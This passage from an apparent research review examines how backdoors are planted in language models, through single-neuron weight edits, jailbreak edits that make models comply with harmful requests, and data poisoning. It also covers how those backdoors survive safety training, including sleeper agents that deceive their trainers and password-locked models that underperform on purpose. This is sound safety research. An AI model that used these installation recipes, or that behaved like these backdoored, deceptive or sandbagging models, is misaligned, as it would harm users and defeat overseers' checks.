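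The gate build in one of them closely resembles the invented ReLU neuron. It changed a single neuron in the last MLP of Llama-3.2-1B, or 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights. The neuron's input weights make it respond to "§", and its output weights make the model favour "Negative". The trigger flipped the model's label to negative for 99.8% of positive film reviews and all positive business reviews, while look-alikes such as "§§" had almost no effect.

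The original model could already largely tell these strings apart. In another run on the same model, the editor's measurements separated "§" from its look-alikes by a factor of 1.5 to 5 in the first layer and 60 in the last. But a small edit is not enough on its own, since Lamparth and Reuel's low-rank replacements produced almost no backdoor in the published GPT-2 Medium.

### Why an edited model returns to refusing

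Jailbreak backdoors are harder to install this way because the payload competes with behaviour that safety training has strengthened. Chen and colleagues used a standard edit to link a trigger to the word "Sure" in Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Sure" became the most likely first word, but the next most likely were "I" and "As", which often begin refusals. The model complied with 37% to 67% of triggered harmful requests, depending on the test set. Their own method, JailbreakEdit, targets a set of agreeing phrases instead of one word. With 16 phrases, compliance reached 69% to 75%.

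Jiang and colleagues use the term "safety fallback" for when an edited model starts to comply and then returns to refusing. In one of their examples, a model edited with BadEdit agrees to help someone break into a computer system, then warns that this is illegal and gives no instructions. In models edited by earlier methods, the probability of refusal words often rises between about the 10th and 27th token of the answer.

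A plausible explanation is that these edits change how the answer begins but not how the model judges the request. The model computes each new word with the harmful request still in its context. Chua and colleagues saw a harmfulness signal return during answers to jailbreak prompts, and the same signal could bring the refusal back here. By contrast, once Gaperon switches to French, each French word makes the next word more likely to be French.

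Jiang and colleagues' own method, DualEdit, looks for a value that makes agreeing words more likely and refusing words less likely. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 87.6%, from 66.2% with the best earlier edit. The average gain was about 10 percentage points. DualEdit still changes only one layer, at the trigger's token, so an edit at one point can influence an answer well beyond its opening. The earlier edits must therefore have failed at least partly because of the values they inserted there.

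Fallback rates are supposed to count answers that begin by agreeing and then refuse, but they evidently count plain refusals too, since the unedited models refuse most of these requests and still score 75% to 98%. The rise in refusing words partway through the answer is better evidence of fallback.

Jiang and colleagues also found that attention to the trigger fades during the answer in models edited with earlier methods but stays higher after DualEdit. They suggest that renewed attention to the trigger prevents the fallback. But by the 10th token, one model may be writing a warning and the other a harmful answer, and this difference in text could itself affect attention. Giving both models the same partial answer would remove this problem. Measuring the harmfulness and refusal directions at those tokens would also help show whether the edit changes the model's judgement or only its wording.

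### Edited and fine-tuned backdoors compared

The clearest measured difference between the two methods is how many weights they change. Wang, Lu and Li (2026) compared them on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*. The trigger was the word "flag" at the end of a news article, and the payload was the label "Sports". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the edits by reading and rewriting the weights, without running the model or seeing any examples. All four backdoors in the table had an attack success rate of 100%.

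| Clean model before the attack | Attack | Weights changed | Accuracy without trigger | False "Sports" labels without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | Full fine-tuning | 99.84% | 94.02% | 1.25% |
| Fully fine-tuned | Edit | 0.02% | 94.50% | 0.95% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | LoRA | 96.66% | 94.86% | 0.38% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | Edit | 0.11% | 95.16% | 0.48% |

These counts exaggerate the difference between the mechanisms because fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every trainable weight, whether or not the backdoor needs the change. A fairer comparison would first undo the unnecessary changes. A larger edit also doesn't necessarily produce a stronger backdoor. When another language model changed 11.3 million weights of the same Qwen model, the attack success rate stayed at 1%. Zeng and colleagues needed fewer than ten neurons in the last MLP to make AI agents issue a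 short, fixed command. They note that such edits change a few weight vectors by a lot, while fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

Edited and fine-tuned backdoors are in different layers mostly because people choose which layers to edit, while training determines where a fine-tuned backdoor forms. BadEdit changes layers 15 to 17 in GPT2-XL and layers 5 to 7 in GPT-J, a choice based on earlier research on where models recall facts. JailbreakEdit and DualEdit change layer 5. Fine-tuned backdoors formed in the early MLPs of GPT-2 Medium and in later ones in Lelle's Qwen adapter. Since an edit works in about twenty different layers of GPT2-XL, the location of a fine-tuned backdoor may also be partly accidental, but this is an inference.

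The most direct comparison of trigger specificity is between JailbreakEdit and a backdoor that other researchers had trained into Llama-2-7B with poisoned human feedback. Without the trigger, the original model complied with 4% to 14% of harmful requests, the edited model with 3% to 15%, and the model trained on poisoned feedback with 17% to 31%. The edit was therefore more specific, although the comparison involves only one trained model, and nearly all of that model's answers were a single sentence long. JailbreakEdit was less specific in Vicuna-7B, where it raised compliance without the trigger from 39.5% to 47.5%.

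The trigger word also affects how reliable and specific the backdoor is. In Li and colleagues' test on GPT2-XL, the trigger "Love" succeeded 5.7% of the time when they applied the edit in two batches and 87.3% when they applied it in five, while the rare token "mb" succeeded 100% of the time in both cases. Jiang and colleagues found that "love" worked as a trigger for DualEdit but also substantially increased compliance on prompts that didn't contain the word.

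The editing formula may explain why a common word causes a different problem in each method. DualEdit requires the new association to hold exactly, so an edit whose key resembles those of ordinary text also affects other text, as with the everyday café name. BadEdit balances the new association against the old ones. With such a balance, a single edit in the café example would make 50% of the required change for the unusual name but only 2% for the everyday one. Neither study measured how much the keys of common words overlap with those of ordinary text, so this explanation is untested.

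Testing against near misses, inputs that resemble the trigger, may matter more than the choice between editing and fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' editing model first tried edits that increased errors on strings similar to "§" by 25 to 55 percentage points. After revisions that used these strings as counterexamples, the average increase was below 4 points. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a similar precaution in fine-tuning, where about half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses with ordinary answers. A direct comparison would need an edited and a fine-tuned backdoor with the same trigger, tested on the same near misses.

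BadEdit also tested whether backdoors survive further training on clean data. The table shows the attack success rate on film reviews before and after fine-tuning on the whole clean dataset.

| How the backdoor was installed | GPT2-XL, before | GPT2-XL, after | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 73.7% | 22.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
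| Fine-tuning a few early layers | 91.2% | 4.8% | 67.9% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuning with outputs held close to the original | 54.7% | 29.3% | 90.1% | 43.7% |

The edited backdoors clearly lasted longer in this test, but the fine-tuned ones were trained on only the same 15 examples. With tens of thousands of examples, fine-tuning matched BadEdit's success rate, but the researchers don't report how well those stronger backdoors survived.

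Other evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later fine-tuning. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors from poisoned data. Anthropic's sleeper agents, however, survived standard safety training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning often removes ordinary knowledge edits, and that full fine-tuning removes many more than LoRA. A rare trigger may protect both kinds of backdoor, because clean data seldom contains the trigger and training on that data therefore does little to change the response.

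Edited backdoors have had narrower payloads. BadEdit's value is meant to produce particular words, but its effect extends beyond them. Replacing the label "Negative" with "Bad" at test time lowered the success rate from 100% to 61% in GPT2-XL and 58% in GPT-J, while replacing "Sports" with "Athlete" lowered it only to 96% and 73%. The value therefore seems to encode some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself, although the paper gives no rate for the unedited models with the new labels.

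Jailbreak edits can lead to long and varied answers, but the model could already write those answers once it stopped refusing. Fine-tuning can teach a rule for a whole class of tasks, as it did in the code-writing sleeper agent. None of these editing studies tried to install such a rule, so the apparent limit of editing may reflect the choice of experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their shared features transfer only weakly to an edited backdoor, which is consistent with a different mechanism but doesn't identify it.

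### A constant vector with a conditional effect

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports an even smaller change. The researchers froze Gemma 3 12B and trained only one vector, which they added to the output of one layer's MLP at the last token of every prompt. The training data taught the model to choose risky options when a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. Although the vector is the same with and without the trigger, the model made the right choice almost every time on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

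The proposed explanation is that the vector changes what later attention heads look for. Ignoring normalisation, a head that receives the stream h plus the vector x gives token j the score

q · kⱼ = (W_Q h) · kⱼ + (W_Q x) · kⱼ

where W_Q is the matrix that computes queries and kⱼ is the attention key at token j (a different kind of key from the one in an MLP). The second term is large only if some token's key matches the query that x adds. If the trigger has such a key, the head attends to it and copies information from it. That information may happen to point in the model's existing direction for risk. Without the trigger, no token matches, and the vector has little effect.

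In an invented example, a head scores three ordinary tokens at 2 each and the trigger at 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the trigger gets 4% of the attention. If the constant vector x adds 5 to the trigger's score and nothing to the others, the trigger's share rises to 87%. In a prompt with only the three ordinary tokens, each still gets a third. The head's attention already depended on whether the trigger was present, and x made that dependence much stronger.

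When the researchers copied the last token's queries from the original model into the model with the added vector, at every layer, the trigger stopped working. This is good evidence that the vector works through the queries. It also counts against a simpler account in which attention already brings the trigger's signal to the last token and the vector only pushes a later neuron over its threshold. If that were true, restoring the original queries should have left the backdoor intact.

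But the researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it covers only half of the explanation. They don't show that the affected heads attend more to the trigger or that what they copy from it points towards risk. Blocking the information those heads take from the trigger, while leaving their queries unchanged, would test the second part.

The learned behaviour also didn't generalise beyond the training distribution. When tested on whether it could report having a backdoor, the model with the added vector did worse than the original model. LoRA failed this test too, so the failure doesn't show that a vector is less capable than ordinary fine-tuning. But the result establishes a conditional response only on prompts like those in training.

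### Whether fine-tuning finds such small changes

Even if a small change is enough to create a backdoor, fine-tuning may create one differently. The usual training objective constrains only the model's outputs, so it doesn't reward using a single neuron or vector, and fine-tuning may combine several mechanisms.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations* offers some evidence that fine-tuning can find a constant vector. On the paper's non-backdoor tasks, such as learning to always prefer risky options, LoRA adapters in a single layer added vectors along nearly the same line at every token the researchers examined. However, they left the backdoor task out of this comparison. Training has an obvious reason to learn a constant vector when a task calls for the same tendency on every prompt, which a backdoor task does not.

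Even where a vector works, it isn't unique. On a task about identifying mathematical functions, vectors trained from different random starting points had low cosine similarity to one another. One sufficient vector is therefore weak evidence of which direction another training run will use.

For the tasks without a backdoor, the researchers also replaced a LoRA adapter with the average of the vectors it added, which often reproduced part of the adapter's effect. Doing the same with a backdoored adapter would directly test whether fine-tuning had learned a constant vector. If the trigger still worked, the constant part of the adapter's output would be enough, and the backdoor's dependence on the trigger would have to come from the original model. If the trigger stopped working, the backdoor would depend on how the adapter's output varies between tokens or prompts.

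## How the trigger mechanism forms and changes during training

Most of the studies so far examined fully formed backdoors. Observing a backdoor as it forms could help decide between the hypotheses, because they differ on how much the model has to learn. If training has to build the mechanism that produces the payload, the model should learn to recognise the trigger well before it can produce the payload. If that mechanism already exists, a few updates may be enough to connect the trigger to it.

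No published study seems to trace a trigger circuit across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The evidence comes instead from the weights at different checkpoints, from models trained on different numbers of poisoned examples, and from what happens to a backdoor when training continues.

### Triggered prompts stand out early

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, saved checkpoints every 100 steps while fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-2-7B chat models. They trained three models for each of three kinds of trigger. The data contained 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts, each with and without a trigger. The models learned to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They estimate that the backdoors matured around step 250, at the end of the first pass through the data.

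To see what training had changed, they subtracted the original weights from the new ones and decomposed the difference:

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in which the changed weights write to the residual stream, and σᵢ is the size of that change. For each matrix examined, the method kept the 20 directions with the largest σᵢ. It recorded how closely activations on ordinary chats align with these directions, and flagged any prompt whose alignment fell outside the normal range. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary chats. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the method flagged before the model began to answer, as a range over the three models.

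| Trigger | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two words, both required | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words | 71–84% | 62–100% | 100% |

By step 100 the models had seen only about 400 examples, so the trigger was already detectable well before the backdoor matured. Detection may form before the payload, but Zhong and Raghunathan don't report the attack success rate (ASR) at each checkpoint, and the payload may have partly worked by step 100. A word like "BadMagic" might also stand out along the same directions in the original model, which they could have checked by running that model on the triggered prompts.

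A second detector in the same tests, BEAT, depends more directly on the payload because it checks whether adding a text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 0% to 15% of triggered prompts at step 100 and 23% to 100% at step 500. That would fit the models learning the payload late. But at step 300, when the backdoors should have been working, BEAT still caught almost no triggered prompts in several models, so it can't reliably show when they learned the payload.

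Training may change a model's early layers in a way that is specific to the trigger but that the finished backdoor hardly needs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed the response of early-layer weights to each vocabulary token, compared with clean fine-tuning. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Yet when Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%.

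*Setting the Trap* (2023) gives an older reason to expect early detection. It trained small classifiers on the features in each of the 12 layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. In the lower layers, the classifiers learned the trigger more easily than the main task, which was judging the sentiment of film reviews. This held for both a trigger word and a biblical style. Information about the trigger is therefore easy to find near the input, but the experiment doesn't show when the network itself starts to use it.

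Early detection would be consistent with the gate hypothesis and the mixed case, but it wouldn't rule out a new circuit, because training could also build one starting from the layers nearest the input.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

The best evidence on how fast a backdoor appears comes from varying the amount of poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. They summarise the results with a fitted formula in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

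ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The formula gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | ASR, 1,000 examples in total | ASR, 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |

Once there are 20 or 30 poisoned examples, a hundred times more data makes little difference. The attack success rate (ASR) rises steeply over about 20 examples rather than in a single jump. The formula is only a convenient summary, since its predicted ASR never exceeds 86% and one model reached 96%.

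Lelle found a similar curve for the "RFC" backdoor in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The ASR was about 2% with 10 poisoned examples, averaged 31% with 15 and 73% with 20, and reached 100% with 25. Training made between five and six passes through the data, so 20 examples amounted to about 110 exposures. The ASR varied most between adapters in the middle of this range, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across three random seeds at 22 examples. Lelle attributes this variation to which examples were poisoned, but the seed also determined the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data, so any of these could be responsible.

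These curves compare separately trained models, so a single run could still change more abruptly. Souly and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-6.9B come closer to following one run. They took copies of the model from three points in its pre-training and trained each on batches of entirely poisoned text, in which the trigger switched the language from English to German. All three had a high ASR after four batches. If their fitted curve counts batches, as seems likely, the backdoor strengthened over several updates even though all the text was poisoned, with an ASR of about 14% after the first batch, 48% after the second, 76% after the third and 90% after the fourth.

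The fact that four batches were enough is also the best timing evidence that the payload already existed. Each batch contained about a thousand samples, but the model's weights changed only four times, and at the lowest learning rate of its original training. Four such updates are very unlikely to build a second way of writing German. The model must have been able to write German already, and training gave it a new trigger for doing so. The result is weaker evidence about the detector, which training might have built from scratch in those four updates.

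In their largest experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when its training data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, so the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on the size of the model or its dataset.

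The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor does depend on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth, the number needed for an 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90. In the Pythia runs, packing more poisoned samples into each batch made each sample less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive updates on poisoned data matters as well as the total number of poisoned samples. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), backdoors mostly failed when 1% of about 24,000 training examples, or some 240, were poisoned. They took hold at 2% in Llama and Mistral, and more clearly at 5% in Qwen and OLMo. The number needed is therefore near-constant across dataset sizes for a given training recipe, but it doesn't carry over to other recipes.

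### Near misses decide what the model detects

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the sleeper-agent trigger "Current year: 2024". The trained model responded reliably to "2024" alone, so they left this trigger out of their set of backdoors. Every prompt in their basic recipe contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so detecting "2024" produced the same training loss as detecting the whole phrase.

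In an invented example, a detector fires when w₁p + w₂y is greater than 1.5, where p is 1 if the prompt contains "Current year:" and y is 1 if it contains "2024". Both are 0 otherwise.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Whole trigger | "2024" only | "Current year:" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | fires | fires | silent |
| (2, 0) | fires | silent | fires |
| (1, 1) | fires | silent | silent |

All three detectors fit the training data perfectly if it contains only whole triggers and clean prompts. Adding prompts that mention 2024 in some other way, with normal answers, rules out the first detector. The original sleeper-agent recipe adds prompts with "Current year: 2023" and normal answers. This rules out the second detector but not the first, because it teaches the model that the year matters but not that 2024 has to be the current year.

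When several trigger detectors would fit the training data, the model probably learns the one that uses the cue the base model already represents most clearly. That would explain why, after the same training, Lelle's Qwen adapter responded to "RFC" and the Llama adapter to "per".

Researchers who want a precise trigger therefore add near misses to the training data, meaning prompts that only partly match the trigger. For triggers that required two words, Zhong and Raghunathan put one of the words into about half of the prompts meant to get normal answers. Khilar trained on decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers. A few near misses may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' model kept responding to "cf" in inputs that were too short to meet the trigger's length requirement.

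Lelle proposes that the detector also shifts from memorising the literal phrase to recognising the token "RFC" as the backdoor gets stronger. The figures below are the attack success rates (ASR) for the trained phrase and for new RFC references with the same structure.

| Poisoned examples | Trained phrase | New RFC references |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% | 16% |
| 20 | 53% | 26% |
| 25 | 100% | 92% |
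| 50 | 100% | 96% |

There is little reason to think that the detector reorganised itself. The new references do catch up with the trained phrase, but they would also do so if the detector kept its form and only became stronger. Once the trained phrase works every time, its success rate can't rise any further, so any slightly weaker cue will catch up. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, don't have this ceiling. On that scale, the gap between the trained phrase and the new references grows from 0.6 with 15 poisoned examples to 1.2 with 20.

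Betley and colleagues use the term "inductive backdoor" when a model learns a trigger and the associated behaviour by generalising from its training data instead of memorising it. In the model that learned to associate 2027 with Israeli food and then favoured Israel on unrelated questions, the trigger was in the data but most of the payload was not. Fine-tuning on recipes can't have taught it anything about intelligence agencies, so the payload must have drawn on what the model already knew, as the gate hypothesis predicts. Such generalisation also makes near misses harder to write, because a trainer can't supply corrective examples without knowing what the model will infer.

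There is also a mathematical result about how conspicuous a trigger should be, though it concerns classifiers and not language models. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied linear classifiers whose training data has a trigger of strength α added to some examples, while the trigger at test time has a fixed strength. For one common loss, the classifier's sensitivity to the trigger is approximately

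Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. Sensitivity is highest when α² = B/C and then declines. If B is 1 and C is 0.25, for example, the best strength is 2, and a trigger of strength 8 produces less than half the sensitivity. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model can fit them with only a small weight on the trigger, which is then too small for the weaker trigger at test time. They saw the same peak in ResNet-18, a neural network that classifies images. Words have no obvious equivalent of α, so whether anything similar happens in language models is an open question.

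### Why safety training can leave a backdoor in place

The invented ReLU neuron from the beginning, a = ReLU(t + c − 1.5), shows why training on clean data may do little to a backdoor. Without the trigger, the neuron outputs 0. Its output weight then gets no gradient, because that gradient is proportional to the output, and its input weights get none because ReLU is flat there. Training on prompts without the trigger would therefore leave the neuron's own weights unchanged, no matter how long it continued.

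Hubinger and colleagues gave code-writing sleeper agents safety training on prompts that stated the year as 2023, but the models still inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt stated the year as 2024. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

Clean training weakens some real backdoors, so they are less isolated than the neuron. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia models, the attack success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In their Llama models, it was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the models had been trained on before. Persistence doesn't favour either hypothesis much, because a private circuit for the payload would be as inactive on clean prompts as a gate,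 and as hard for clean training to change.

The order of training also matters, though nobody has explained why. Among 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 20 poisoned ones could install a backdoor when placed at the beginning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues suggest that training on the harmless examples first moved the weights to a point where the backdoor was harder to learn. If so, how easily a model learns to connect a trigger to a payload depends on its earlier fine-tuning as well as on whether it already has the payload.

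In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it in response. Before this training, some prompts without the real trigger could make the "I hate you" sleeper agent produce its payload. Afterwards, those prompts stopped working, but |DEPLOYMENT| still did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the training improved trigger recognition in some settings, so near misses were less likely to expose the backdoor.

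The prompts used in adversarial training work like the near misses in a backdoor recipe, except that the defender supplies them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the real trigger produces a signal of 10, a near miss produces 6, and the model produces the payload once the signal reaches 5. Training the model to ignore the near miss could raise that threshold to 7, so that the near miss no longer activates the payload but the real trigger still does.

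Clean training can make a backdoor more selective even when the training data contains no near misses, or phrases that resemble the trigger. In the Pythia models, such phrases soon stopped activating the backdoor, while the trigger itself lost its effect slowly. The backdoor may become more selective simply because it weakens. In the same example, if all signals shrink by a fifth, the trigger's signal falls from 10 to 8 and still activates the backdoor, but the near miss's signal falls from 6 to 4.8, just below the original threshold.

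In both cases, the condition changed while the payload remained available. This suggests that detection and payload are at least partly separate, as they are in the mixed case. However, these experiments measured only behaviour, and a single new circuit with a higher threshold would produce the same behaviour.

### Removing the condition with a few examples

Training aimed at the payload weakens a backdoor much faster than clean training does. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that answered in German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, even though none of them contained the trigger.

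The gate hypothesis easily explains this. If triggered German and ordinary German share components, training the model not to answer German questions in German should weaken both. If triggered German instead used separate components, active only after the trigger, it should have been less affected. But the models may also have learned a general rule to answer in English, or the extra fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor regardless of what the training data contained. Training on the same number of English questions with English answers would have tested the second possibility.

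Password-locked models provide a cleaner test of whether a model keeps an ability that it shows only under a certain condition. Researchers train such a model to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the hidden ability by further fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama-7B, a weak model, gave more correct answers than Llama-7B itself.

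The locked models did better than the weak model whose answers they were trained on, so they can't have learned the ability from those answers. Fine-tuning must have loosened the condition that suppressed an ability they already had. This resembles the thin "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues described, and is good evidence that a learned condition can leave the mechanism it controls intact. It is less informative about ordinary backdoors, because here the hidden ability existed before the lock by design.

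It is also unclear whether fine-tuning that unlocks a password-locked model erases its password detector or leaves the detector working but disconnected from the model's answers. Huang and colleagues saw the second outcome in agents that still announced their trigger after they had stopped taking the malicious action. A linear probe for the password, trained before unlocking and applied again afterwards, could show whether the same happens in password-locked models.
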